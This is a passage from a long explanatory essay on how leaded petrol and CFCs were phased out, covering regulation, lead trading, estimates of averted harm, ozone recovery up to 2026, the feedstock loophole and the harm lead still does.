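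In 1982 the EPA set out to loosen the limits, particularly for small refiners, and its administrator, Anne Gorsuch, reportedly told one of them that she would not enforce the rules. During the debate, survey results showed that blood lead had fallen along with petrol lead, and the agency tightened the limits instead. From November 1982 leaded petrol could contain an average of up to 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, however much unleaded a refinery sold. In 1985 the EPA cut this to 0.5 grams from July and 0.1 grams from January 1986. Leaded fuel for road vehicles was banned in 1996.

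American petrol contained a little over 2 grams of lead a gallon in the early 1970s. By late 1982 about half the petrol sold was unleaded, for cars with converters, and the limits allowed 1.1 grams in the rest, so the average was about 0.55. Converters had therefore cut the lead by roughly half, and the limits had halved what remained. After 1985 the limits caused most of the fall, because they removed 90 per cent of the lead from leaded petrol in a few months, whereas replacing the old cars would have taken a decade or more.

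### Trading and banking lead

Removing lead cost some refineries much more than others. A modern refinery could raise octane by processing the oil further, while an old one might have needed expensive new equipment. From 1982 the EPA let refiners trade the right to use lead.

Suppose a modern refinery and an old one each make 100 million gallons of petrol in a quarter, with 1.5 grams of lead a gallon, and the limit is 1.1. Each has to remove 40 million grams. If this costs the modern refinery 1 cent a gram and the old one 4 cents, they pay $400,000 and $1.6 million, or $2 million in all. With trading, the modern refinery removes 80 million grams for $800,000 and sells its spare allowance of 40 million grams to the old refinery at 2 cents a gram, also for $800,000. The modern refinery then breaks even, and the old one pays half of what it would have paid. Total lead is 220 tonnes either way,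 but trading cuts the total cost from $2 million to $800,000.

In 1985 the EPA also allowed banking. A refinery that went below the limit that year could save the difference and use it until the end of 1987. If the modern refinery made 100 million gallons at 0.6 grams per gallon when the limit was 1.1, it saved 50 million grams. It could use those grams to sell another 100 million gallons at 0.6 in 1986, when the limit was 0.1. The total amount of lead stayed the same, but part of the reduction came a year early, and old refineries got more time to adapt.

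More than half of American refineries took part, and later reviews estimated the savings at roughly $250 million a year. Trading also divided the opposition, because a refiner with credits to sell profited from a strict limit. But the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 1986 that the EPA was slow to find errors in the reports. The rules also let small businesses that mixed ethanol into leaded petrol claim credits for diluting it, which added hundreds of traders for the EPA to supervise.

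The EPA had justified the 1985 cuts with a study, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*. The agency estimated that in 1986 the cuts would cost refiners $608 million, in 1983 dollars, and bring the country about $7.8 billion in benefits. Lower blood pressure in adults accounted for $5.9 billion of that, and the evidence for this effect was new. Without it, the benefits were still about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. They included $600 million for children's health, which counted savings on medical care and extra teaching but left out lost earnings.

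The study also estimated that drivers would save $914 million on maintenance, because lead corroded spark plugs and exhaust systems, and $187 million on fuel, for a total of $1.1 billion. Even without counting the harm to children, leaded petrol was costing Americans more than it saved refiners, and it had probably done so for years without anyone calculating the total.

### What replaced lead

Petrol still needed octane. American refiners first turned to more intensive processing, which increased the share of benzene and similar compounds, and then to an additive called MTBE, which leaked from storage tanks into groundwater. After states began banning MTBE around 2000, ethanol took its place. Nearly all American petrol now contains about 10 per cent of it. Refiners typically start with petrol of about 84 octane and add ethanol, which behaves in the mixture as if it were about 113:

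0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 113 ≈ 87

and 87 is the ordinary American grade.

Midgley had tested alcohol blends in 1921, and Britain, France and Brazil all had alcohol fuels on sale by the early 1930s. In the United States, however, the supply of alcohol was an obstacle. Americans used roughly 9 billion gallons of petrol in 1925, so a 10 per cent blend would have needed about 900 million gallons of alcohol, many times what distillers made, and Prohibition was in force. Supply might have grown if the government had kept lead off the market, as the supply of CFC substitutes did after 1987. The 1926 committee could not have known whether it would, because refiners had no reason to try increasing it.

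### The last hundred countries

By 2002 most rich countries had stopped selling leaded petrol, but more than a hundred other countries still sold it. That year, at a UN summit in Johannesburg, governments, oil and car companies and campaign groups formed the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, with UNEP as its secretariat. It had no power to set limits or restrict trade. It paid for blood tests and fuel tests, advised ministries on standards, and addressed the common fear that unleaded fuel would wreck older engines, whose valves relied on a coating of lead. Tests showed this was seldom a problem in ordinary driving.

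Leaded petrol ended fastest where governments had few refineries to rebuild. In 2001, African governments agreed in Dakar to end its use south of the Sahara, and they did so by January 2006. Many of those countries imported their fuel and could switch by ordering unleaded petrol instead. Countries with old refineries took longer, as did those at war or under sanctions. Afghanistan, North Korea and Myanmar had stopped by 2016, and Iraq and Yemen followed. Algeria, which had state-owned refineries, was last.

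Barrett's analysis makes this slowness surprising. Lead from exhaust mostly falls near the road, so a country that bans leaded fuel gets nearly all of the benefit, whatever its neighbours do. Countries therefore faced no prisoner's dilemma and needed no treaty. Yet the CFC phase-out, which required worldwide cooperation, took about half as long from first limit to last use. A country's own interest had little effect until someone in its government knew about it and had the means to act. The ozone treaty supplied deadlines, money and officials in every capital whose job was to report the figures. Nothing comparable existed for lead until 2002, and the partnership then completed the phase-out in 19 years with far less money.

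### The conditions for success

Writers on the ozone treaty often attribute its success to favourable circumstances. The paper *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a tangible harm, scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that outweighed costs for most countries. Barrett calls the starting conditions "unusually favorable".

| Condition | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
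|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Held from the start | Held from the start |
| Available substitutes | Held for spray cans; regulation brought out most of the others | Held from the 1920s, with drawbacks |
| Low cost | Forecast in 1987; lower in practice because of innovation | Held by 1985; trading reduced it further |
| A single identifiable product | Partly created by the treaty, which controlled a few factories instead of many uses | Held |
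| Benefits to those who pay | Held in rich countries; the fund created it for poorer ones | Held for drivers, who did not know it; trading created it for some refiners |

Lead met most of these conditions long before the United States restricted it, so they cannot be sufficient. Having few producers even hindered regulation of lead for decades. A small number of companies is easier for regulators to deal with, but those companies can also more easily agree on a public position and fund a single laboratory. With CFCs, having few producers helped only after evidence had come from outside the industry and the largest producer had changed its position.

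Regulation created the conditions that people most often mistake for luck. In 1986 an expert would have said that there was no good replacement for CFCs in refrigeration and that the cost of doing without them was uncertain. Ten years later the replacements looked like a fortunate feature of the problem. But some advantages existed before regulation. CFCs were already a small part of their makers' business and of the economy, which no deadline could have brought about. Sabel and Victor's argument is therefore strongest on substitutes and cost, and weaker on who stands to lose.

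Methyl bromide, which was regulated under the same treaty, offers a comparison with CFCs. In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that richer countries would stop using it in 2005, except for "critical uses", where losing it would cause significant market disruption. American strawberry and tomato growers, who used it to sterilise soil, argued that they qualified. The United States got permission to use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005, and it kept receiving exemptions for strawberries until 2016. Alternatives existed, although growers disputed how well they worked. Unlike with CFCs, the cost of the phase-out fell on users who depended on the chemical, had allies in Congress and, unlike DuPont, had no new product to sell.

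## Results: the damage averted, repaired and still present in 2026

Arguments about the results of the two phase-outs often confuse harm that never happened with harm that has healed. Suppose H is the harm today, P the harm at its worst, B the harm before anyone used the product, and C the harm there would be today if use had simply continued. Then

averted = C − H

repaired = P − H

remaining = H − B

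Scientists can measure H and P, and sometimes B. Nobody can observe C, so every figure for damage averted comes from a model or an extrapolation.

The level of chlorine and bromine over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole, according to Stephen Montzka of NOAA in the World Meteorological Organization's news release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). About two-thirds of the excess therefore remains.

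### The ozone loss that did not happen

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues published the best-known estimate of the ozone loss averted, in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* Their model let chemistry, sunlight, temperature and winds affect one another. Ozone warms the stratosphere by absorbing sunlight, so losing it cools the air and changes the winds. They compared a run in which production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3 per cent a year without regulation with one in which emissions followed the path expected under the treaty. The difference between the two runs is the estimated damage averted.

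Without limits on CFCs, the world would have lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The loss would have been gradual at first. In the 2050s, the tropical lower stratosphere would have become cold enough for the cloud reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole, and nearly all the ozone in that layer would have disappeared within about five years. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn would have more than doubled in the northern mid-latitude summer. NASA said people in a city like Washington would burn in about five minutes.

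At 3 per cent a year, production grows roughly tenfold between 1987 and 2065. CFC use grew faster than that before 1974, so the rate is reasonable. The assumption that nobody would have acted for nearly eighty years, however much ozone was lost, is weaker. Governments would probably have stepped in well before 2065, but too late to prevent decades of ozone loss, because CFCs last so long. The simulation therefore overstates the benefit of acting in 1987 rather than later, because it compares the phase-out with no action at all.

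Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues made a more cautious estimate in 2015, which needed far less extrapolation because it covered only years that had already passed. They calculated that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40 per cent larger by 2013, and the very cold Arctic spring of 2011 would have produced a deep ozone hole there too. Ozone loss over the northern mid-latitudes, where most people live, would have more than doubled to about 15 per cent.

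In 2013, Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated from the avoided radiation that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year, or 14 per cent of the total. They assumed that, without the treaty, people would have spent as much time in the sun as before. If people had avoided the sun instead, there would have been fewer cancers, but they would have had to spend more time indoors.

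### The warming that did not happen

CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and ultraviolet light stunts plants, which take carbon dioxide out of the air. Paul Young and colleagues combined both effects in one calculation in *The Montreal Protocol Protects the Terrestrial Carbon Sink* (2021). They fed the ozone loss from an unregulated world into a climate model, worked out how much extra ultraviolet light would reach the ground, and reduced plant growth accordingly.

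By the last two decades of this century, plants and soils in the simulated world without CFC controls held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon. Most of that carbon was in the air instead, adding 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide and 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. The greenhouse effect of the CFCs themselves added about 1.7°C. Adding 0.8°C for the carbon lost from plants and soils gives the usually quoted total of 2.5°C, on top of the warming from burning fossil fuels.

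The 1.7°C is the more certain part, because physicists know how CFCs absorb heat. The part that depends on plants is less certain, because most experiments have exposed plants to much smaller increases in ultraviolet light than the simulation produces. The whole figure also depends on decades of unchecked growth in CFC use. IISD reports a smaller estimate, that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

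### The 1.2 million deaths a year

When UNEP announced the end of leaded petrol in 2021, it said that the phase-out would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and save the world economy $2.44 trillion a year. Both numbers come from *The Global Benefits From the Phaseout of Leaded Fuel* (2011), by Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield, which scaled up studies of the benefits in particular countries to the whole world. The estimated yearly benefits included about 125,000 child deaths prevented, 322 million IQ points saved and 58 million crimes prevented.

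Those deaths were estimated rather than counted, and the scaling is questionable because the best national studies came from rich countries with many cars, which had more lead to remove than countries with few cars. The economic total also includes savings from reduced crime, and researchers disagree about how much lead affects crime. In a 2022 review, Anthony Higney, Nick Hanley and Mirko Moro found that journals had favoured studies reporting a strong link, and concluded that lead might explain 7 to 28 per cent of the fall in American homicide.

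Tsai and Hatfield attributed about 1.2 million deaths a year to petrol lead, roughly 2 per cent of the 55 million or so deaths worldwide when they wrote. Published estimates of deaths from all sources of lead in 2019 range from 0.9 million to 5.5 million. Given that range, 1.2 million is plausible for petrol alone, but the true number could be several times higher or lower. The evidence supports little more than an estimate on the order of a million a year.

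### Two ozone holes, a year apart

WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, depending on the measure. Its ozone mass deficit, the amount of ozone needed to bring the whole hole up to 220 Dobson units, peaked at 36.7 million tonnes, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. According to NOAA (2026), it averaged 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, and peaked on 18 September at about 90 per cent of the record area, set in 2000.

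The two years differed because of the weather. Antarctic ozone loss depends on the polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole in winter and spring. Large atmospheric waves rising from below disturb it. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026), a Portuguese-language report on WMO's findings, describes warm spells in mid-September 2025 that slowed the loss and helped break up the vortex early, in October. In August and September 2026 the waves were unusually weak, so the vortex stayed strong and wide, and a larger area was cold enough for ozone-destroying clouds.

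NOAA and NASA put the average area of the 2025 hole at 18.7 million square kilometres over the same dates, so the hole grew by about 6.3 million in a year. Newman estimates that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 peak. By this rough comparison, the weather changed the area almost twice as much in one year as falling chlorine did in 26. Spread evenly, the reduction from falling chlorine is about 0.13 million square kilometres a year, and the change from 2025 to 2026 was nearly fifty times that. The small hole in 2025 was therefore weak evidence that the ozone layer had healed, and the large one in 2026 does not show that healing has stopped.

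Firmer evidence comes from many years of data and from the pattern of the changes. The hole has tended to form later in the season, which Newman takes as a sign of healing because ozone loss builds up more slowly with less chlorine. Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues tested the cause directly in *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone* (2025). They used models to work out which months and altitudes should improve first if falling chlorine were responsible, and compared this with the expected effects of weather and greenhouse gases. The satellite record matched the chlorine pattern, and the researchers put their confidence at 95 per cent.

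Outside the polar regions the change is smaller. Ozone between 35 and 60 degrees north is still about 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 average, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando*. Swiss scientists helped establish that earlier level with measurements at Arosa and Davos, which reached their hundredth year in 2026. Yearly ultraviolet doses in parts of Europe have risen by up to 20 per cent since 1995, mostly because of fewer clouds, according to the same report, so people there may be getting more ultraviolet light even as the ozone layer recovers.

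### When the ozone layer will be back

Scientists working for the treaty's members assess the ozone layer every four years. Their 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The next edition is NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Its executive summary comes out first, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. In November 2026, ABC Audio was already reporting that the ozone hole would recover in the 2070s, while NOAA said only "later this century".

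"Recovery" can refer to either ozone or chlorine, and the two recover at different times. Scientists summarise the chlorine as equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). This adds up the chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, counts each bromine atom as many chlorine atoms because it destroys far more ozone, and allows for how quickly each gas breaks down. The benchmark is the 1980 level, which was 1,071 parts per trillion at mid-latitudes.

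| What returns to its 1980 level | Expected year |
|---|---|
| Ozone over most of the world (2022 assessment) | 2040 |
| Ozone over the Arctic (2022 assessment) | 2045 |
| Ozone over Antarctica (2022 assessment) | 2066 |
| Mid-latitude EESC, if 0.5% of feedstock leaks | 2066 |
| Mid-latitude EESC, if 3.6% of feedstock leaks | 2073 |

Ozone over most of the world should return to its earlier level decades before chlorine does, because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Some of the expected recovery is therefore a side effect of climate change rather than a result of the treaty. The last two rows of the table cover feedstock, which the treaty does not limit.

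### The illegal CFC-11

After the 2010 deadline, the only emissions of CFC-11 should have been leaks from old foam and equipment, and these should have shrunk each year. In May 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent, since 2012.

They could tell without inspecting a single factory. Rearranging the equation for a gas with stock B and lifetime τ gives its emissions:

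E = dB/dt + B/τ

If the air holds 5.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 and the gas has an average lifetime of 52 years, about 104,000 tonnes break down each year. If the stock falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have added 54,000. When the decline slowed after 2012, either rising emissions or a change in the winds had to explain it. Montzka's group found that winds could explain only part of the slowdown.

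The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues supplied the physical evidence, using weather models and frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to trace the polluted air back to its source. They found that annual emissions from eastern China, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes.

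Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. Montzka's group reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes by 2019, close to the level before the rise. Detecting the breach took about five years and reducing the emissions took one or two more, which was quick compared with the original CFC phase-out, even though the producers were hiding their work.

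The eastern Chinese emissions accounted for only 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and nobody has located the source of the rest. Few monitoring stations are downwind of other industrial regions, so a similar factory in much of Asia, Africa or South America might have gone untraced. Much of the illegal gas is still inside the foam and will leak out over decades.

### The feedstock exemption

Feedstock, which the rules allow factories to use up in making other chemicals, is now a larger problem than illegal CFC-11. Winn (2026), in *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years*, explains that negotiators relied partly on industry estimates that about half a per cent of feedstock leaked. Negotiators thought companies would limit leaks because leaked feedstock is lost profit. They also expected feedstock use to decline, since one of the main feedstocks, carbon tetrachloride,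 was mostly used to make CFCs.

Neither expectation came true. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, report that feedstock use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. They put leakage at 3.6 per cent of production for most of the chemicals: 2.5 per cent during production, 0.5 per cent during distribution and 0.6 per cent during conversion into other chemicals. For carbon tetrachloride they use 4.3 per cent.

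The errors in expected feedstock use and leakage multiply. Negotiators expected 100 tonnes of feedstock to release half a tonne. When use has grown from 100 tonnes to 263 and 3.6 per cent leaks, the release is about 9.5 tonnes, nineteen times as much by weight.

Some of the growth comes from efforts to limit climate change. Carbon tetrachloride is used to make newer refrigerants that replace climate-warming ones, and electric-car batteries contain a plastic made from HCFC-142b. Luke Western, one of Reimann's co-authors, told Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, that this was like charging an electric car with power from fossil fuels.

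Reimann and colleagues found the leaks by comparing what factories reported with what was in the air, the same method that exposed the illegal CFC-11. They then projected emissions to 2100 for three levels of leakage, weighting each gas by how much ozone it destroys compared with CFC-11. With current leakage, emissions fall from 90,000 tonnes in 2024 to 63,000 in 2050. If factories had cut leaks to 0.5 per cent from 2024, emissions would fall to 30,000 tonnes, and with no leaks they would fall to 15,000.

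The often-quoted delay of seven years, with a range of 6 to 11, is the difference between 2066 and 2073 in the table. It is a delay in the return of mid-latitude EESC to its 1980 level, which the paper uses as a stand-in for ozone recovery. It does not mean that the Antarctic hole will close in 2073, although the 2022 estimate for the hole is also 2066. The projection also assumes that demand for new refrigerants and plastics will keep growing for at least some years. The leakage rate is better supported, because factory data and air measurements agree on it.

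Factories could prevent most of the delay by reducing leaks, especially of carbon tetrachloride, and Solomon expects the industry to find alternatives, as it did with CFCs. When the treaty's members met in November 2025, the group negotiating on feedstocks could not reach agreement (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). The quick procedure for tightening limits may not help, because the treaty's definition of production excludes feedstocks and changing it would probably need an amendment.

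### Fewer stations and less money

The world relies on air measurements to find such problems, but the network that makes them is shrinking. The number of ground stations measuring ozone has fallen from about 130 to about 110. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. The hole over Halley Bay was discovered because a few people kept taking measurements that seemed pointless, and the next unexpected problem may be found the same way.

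The Montreal Protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, from 2 to 7 November 2026. They discussed new monitoring stations in regions with poor coverage, particularly in the Global South, but made no decision because they could not agree on how host countries would run them. They also discussed a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, which does not harm ozone but is one of the strongest greenhouse gases the treaty controls. Members encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily and asked scientists for more analysis.

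The parties to the treaty agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Of this, $360 million is new contributions and $335 million is left over from earlier years. The total is 28 per cent lower than the record $965 million for 2024 to 2026, a figure given in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's technology panel had estimated the need at $1.28 to $1.75 billion, according to the trade publication Refindustry (2026).

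The cut is less alarming for the ozone layer than it looks, because the fund evidently had unspent money and much of its work now concerns HFCs, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. The secretariat describes the package as adequate. But less money means less help for poorer countries with the licensing and customs controls that stop illegal trade in all the gases.

The secretariat could also run short of money. According to one projection for members in July 2026, if only 75 per cent of their contributions arrived, cash would fall below the required reserve by 2031 and the secretariat could no longer operate. Members responded in Kigali with small savings, such as a trial of four-day preparatory meetings in place of five-day ones. The secretariat would have to operate for decades after 2031 to still be in place when the ozone layer recovers.

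### Lead in children and in the ground

The clearest result for lead is the fall in exposure. The median blood lead level of young American children fell 96 per cent, to about 0.6 µg/dL in 2017–18. That is still about three times the level Patterson thought natural. Russell Flegal and Donald Smith later used ancient bones to estimate a lower natural level of 0.016 µg/dL. By that estimate, today's children have nearly forty times as much lead in their blood as people did before industry.

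Some of the lead still in the air came from vehicle exhausts long ago. Eléonore Resongles and colleagues compared the lead isotopes in airborne particles collected in London between 2014 and 2018 with those in petrol. In 2021 they estimated that leaded petrol had supplied 32 to 43 per cent of the lead in the particles, although Britain had ended general sales about fifteen years before the sampling. Traffic and wind keep stirring up dust from roads and soil, which puts the lead back into the air.

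For a 2024 study, Gabriel Filippelli and colleagues collected nearly 16,000 soil samples from US homes. About one in four had more than 200 parts per million of lead, the level at which the EPA had just begun to recommend further investigation. The lead came from old paint and industry as well as petrol. Replacing all the contaminated soil would cost between $290 billion and $1.2 trillion. Covering it with clean soil or mulch is much cheaper but leaves the lead in place.

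People in poorer countries are exposed to more lead from current products. UNICEF and the campaign group Pure Earth estimated in 2020 that about one in three of the world's children, up to 800 million, had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL. The sources include badly run battery recycling, paint, glazed pottery, cookware and spices. Spice processors in Bangladesh coloured turmeric with lead chromate, a bright yellow pigment. After researchers revealed this in 2019, the government fined sellers and warned the public. By 2021, the share of turmeric samples from markets that contained lead had fallen from 47 per cent to zero.

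### How much harm lead still does

Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, economists working for the World Bank, published the highest prominent estimate in 2023, in *Global Health Burden and Cost of Lead Exposure in Children and Adults*. They estimated that in 2019 lead caused 5.5 million deaths from heart disease and strokes (range 2.3 to 8.3 million) and the loss of 765 million IQ points among children under five. They put the total cost at $6 trillion, or 6.9 per cent of world output. More than 90 per cent of the harm was in low- and middle-income countries.

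The IQ figure averages nearly six points for every child born in a year, about what McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimate that Americans born in the late 1960s lost. The two studies converted lead into IQ differently, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, childhood lead poisoning has continued after the end of leaded petrol.

The estimate of deaths is six times the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's first estimate for the same year, 0.9 million. The institute had counted only the deaths that lead causes by raising blood pressure. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana used studies that followed American adults for years and related their blood lead directly to deaths. This method captures other ways that lead damages arteries, but also the effects of any other difference between people with more and less lead, such as smoking, that the studies did not fully adjust for. The institute's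 2023 figure of more than 3.5 million is closer to the higher estimate.

Both calculations rely on models for many poorer countries, where few people's blood has been tested for lead. Better surveys could raise or lower the totals substantially, but the world still has no monitoring network for lead comparable to the Dobson network for ozone.

### The last leaded fuel

Piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The standard grade, 100LL, contains up to about 2 grams of lead a gallon, roughly as much as American car petrol did in the early 1970s. These aircraft released about 470 tons of lead over the United States in 2017, some 70 per cent of the country's airborne lead emissions that year. Cars had released about 200,000 tons a year, some four hundred times as much, but the lead from aircraft disproportionately affects people who live beside small airports. Sammy Zahran and colleagues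 analysed about 14,000 children's blood tests around Reid-Hillview airport in California and found that lead levels rose with closeness to the airport, time spent downwind and the number of flights.

In October 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from aviation fuel endangers public health. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry aim to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by the end of 2030, 107 years after tetraethyl lead first went on sale. A 2024 law requires airports that were selling 100LL, a leaded aviation gasoline, to keep doing so until then or until they can offer an approved unleaded replacement. Congress gave Alaska, where many villages depend on small aircraft, until the end of 2032.

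Substitutes for leaded fuel are harder to find for aircraft than they were for cars. Some aircraft engines need 100-octane fuel to run safely at full power, and an engine failure is more dangerous in the air than on the road. The University of North Dakota switched its training fleet to an unleaded fuel in 2023 but went back to leaded within months, after mechanics found unusual wear in the exhaust valves. People had worried about the same wear in old cars, where it turned out to be rare. The FAA has approved a 100-octane unleaded fuel for most piston aircraft, but some owners report that it damages paint and seals. The delay is partly an engineering problem, but the 1996 ban also did not cover aircraft, and for years few people worked hard on a replacement.

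### What heals and what does not

The ozone layer can rebuild itself because sunlight constantly makes new ozone from ordinary oxygen. Recovery is slow because CFC-11 lasts about 52 years in the air and CFC-12 about 100, but people need only keep chlorine from building up again.

Unlike the ozone layer, a child's brain has no natural process for reversing lead damage. In a 1990s trial of whether removing the lead would help, Walter Rogan and colleagues gave 780 American toddlers with blood lead levels of 20 to 44 µg/dL either a placebo or succimer, a drug that binds lead so that the body can excrete it. Succimer lowered blood lead for several months, but three years later the treated children did no better on tests of intelligence, behaviour or language. A follow-up at age seven also found no benefit.

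The losses also last into middle age. A study in Dunedin, New Zealand, has followed about a thousand people since their birth in 1972–73, and tested more than half of them for lead at 11. Aaron Reuben and colleagues reported in 2017 that each extra 5 µg/dL of lead in the blood at that age went with an IQ 1.6 points lower at 38, after allowing for childhood IQ, the mother's IQ and social class. Rich and poor children in Dunedin had similar lead levels, probably because petrol exposed them all, so poverty is less likely to explain the difference than in American studies.

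The contrast between the two cases is less clear when harm to people is counted in both. Ultraviolet light that reached someone's skin in the 1990s has already damaged it, and skin cancers take decades to appear. Harry Slaper and colleagues calculated in 1996 that even with the treaty's limits, the extra skin cancer from ozone loss would peak at close to 10 per cent around the middle of this century, long after ozone loss had peaked. Doctors can cure most skin cancers if they catch them early, but they cannot restore IQ lost to lead exposure.

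A population can still recover from lead as children with less of it in their blood grow up and replace older people. Blood lead levels in American children were still high in the early 1980s, and people born then will reach 90 in the 2070s, about when researchers expect the ozone hole to recover.

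## Luck, selection and how much two cases can prove

Governments ended the sale of CFCs and of leaded petrol for cars, and much of the damage has since shrunk. A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that societies will correct the next slow harm. The ozone layer may have survived by luck. People may remember these two harms because they ended, while others continued or never came to light. Two cases are also a very small sample.

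### What would count as luck

Here, an outcome counts as lucky if a small change that nobody controlled would have reversed it. A committee's bad decision is not bad luck, because the committee could have decided otherwise. An outcome is also not lucky if such a change would only have delayed it.

Most of the accidents of discovery fail this test. Other scientists would probably have found both the ozone hole and the lead sooner or later. These accidents probably changed only when people learned of the harm, though the timing mattered a great deal to anyone exposed in the meantime.

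Paul Crutzen, a Dutch chemist who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, described a more serious kind of luck in his prize lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995). He argued that if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have opened everywhere, in all seasons, during the 1970s. Chemists would probably not yet have known enough to identify the cause or had the instruments to measure it. Before 1974, nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine would do in the stratosphere, so he concluded that humanity had been "extremely lucky".

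### Why bromine is worse

Chlorine does less damage than it might because other gases in the stratosphere bind most of it. Crutzen sets out the reactions in *The Ozone Hole* (2004), a short essay. A chlorine atom can take a hydrogen atom from methane:

Cl + CH₄ → HCl + CH₃

Chlorine monoxide can also combine with nitrogen dioxide:

ClO + NO₂ → ClONO₂

Most ozone is in the lower stratosphere. Away from the poles, these reactions leave only a few per cent of the chlorine there able to destroy ozone at any moment.

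Bromine atoms do not react with methane in this way, because the reaction would need energy that the cold air cannot supply. The compounds that do bind bromine break up much faster than those that bind chlorine, so about half of the bromine is active in daylight. Bromine can also destroy ozone without loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height. Bromine monoxide reacts with chlorine monoxide and frees both atoms:

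BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂

Scientists therefore count one bromine atom as roughly 60 chlorine atoms.

By a rough calculation, the trouble could have started around 1957 if companies had released bromine instead of chlorine. Crutzen puts the chlorine in the stratosphere at about 3 parts per billion, six times the natural level, so industry supplied about 2.5. If one bromine atom destroys as much ozone as 60 chlorine atoms, about 40 parts per trillion of bromine would have had the same effect. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the air held just under 10 parts per trillion of CFCs in 1950. Each molecule of the common CFCs carries two or three chlorine atoms, so this was about 20 parts per trillion of chlorine. The same amount of bromine, growing by 10 per cent a year, would have reached 40 parts per trillion about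 seven years later.

That date is too early. Air takes several years to carry gases into the stratosphere, and many bromine compounds break down sooner than CFCs do. Bromine's ability to destroy ozone also depends partly on chlorine, which would have been scarcer. Crutzen's date, the 1970s, allows for such delays and looks reasonable.

### How close the bromine world was

The change Crutzen imagined was substantial. Seawater contains nearly 300 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight, and bromine has always cost more, so a company looking for a cheap refrigerant had a strong reason to choose chlorine. Chemical companies did sell similar gases containing bromine, called halons, but mainly for fire extinguishers, where bromine's ability to stop a flame justified the price. For decades, the largest use of bromine was in leaded petrol, whose makers added a bromine compound to carry lead out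 of the engine.

By the definition above, industry's choice of chlorine was not luck, but nobody made that choice to protect the ozone layer. Midgley's team wanted a cheap gas that would not burn or poison people. If bromine had been cheaper than chlorine, no law or test in 1930 would have stopped them from using it. Society's institutions therefore deserve no credit for the protection that bromine's price provided.

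Crutzen's account of what would have followed is also open to question, because a bromine hole would have been much easier to notice than the real one. Guan and colleagues used climate models to estimate when ozone loss would first have stood out from natural variation if today's satellites had been operating since 1950. In the tropical upper stratosphere, the answer was 1957. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent, which supplied about 69 per cent of the ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine added by people in 1950. But ground stations measured the total ozone overhead, which in the 1950s varied naturally by at least twice as much as the loss. A hole over Europe and North America would have shown up in those measurements within a few years.

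If the bromine hole had opened in 1965, scientists would have seen the ozone disappearing but known much less about why. The chemistry was still new in 1974, and scientists knew it partly because of a dispute over aircraft. Crutzen had shown in 1970 that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone in a catalytic cycle. Britain, France and the United States were planning supersonic airliners that would release those gases in the stratosphere, and the possible damage led governments to pay for research on ozone, so Molina and Rowland could look up many of the reaction rates they needed.

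In Crutzen's scenario, the world would most likely still have corrected itself, but poorly, several years after severe damage over populated countries.

### Bad luck in the same record

A discount for good luck should also allow for bad luck. The Antarctic hole itself needed a run of unfortunate conditions. Crutzen lists five, including temperatures below about −80 °C and winds that carry chlorine-rich air down from above. Since the polar reaction chain needs two chlorine monoxide molecules at once, the rate of loss follows the square of their concentration:

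rate of ozone loss ∝ [ClO]²

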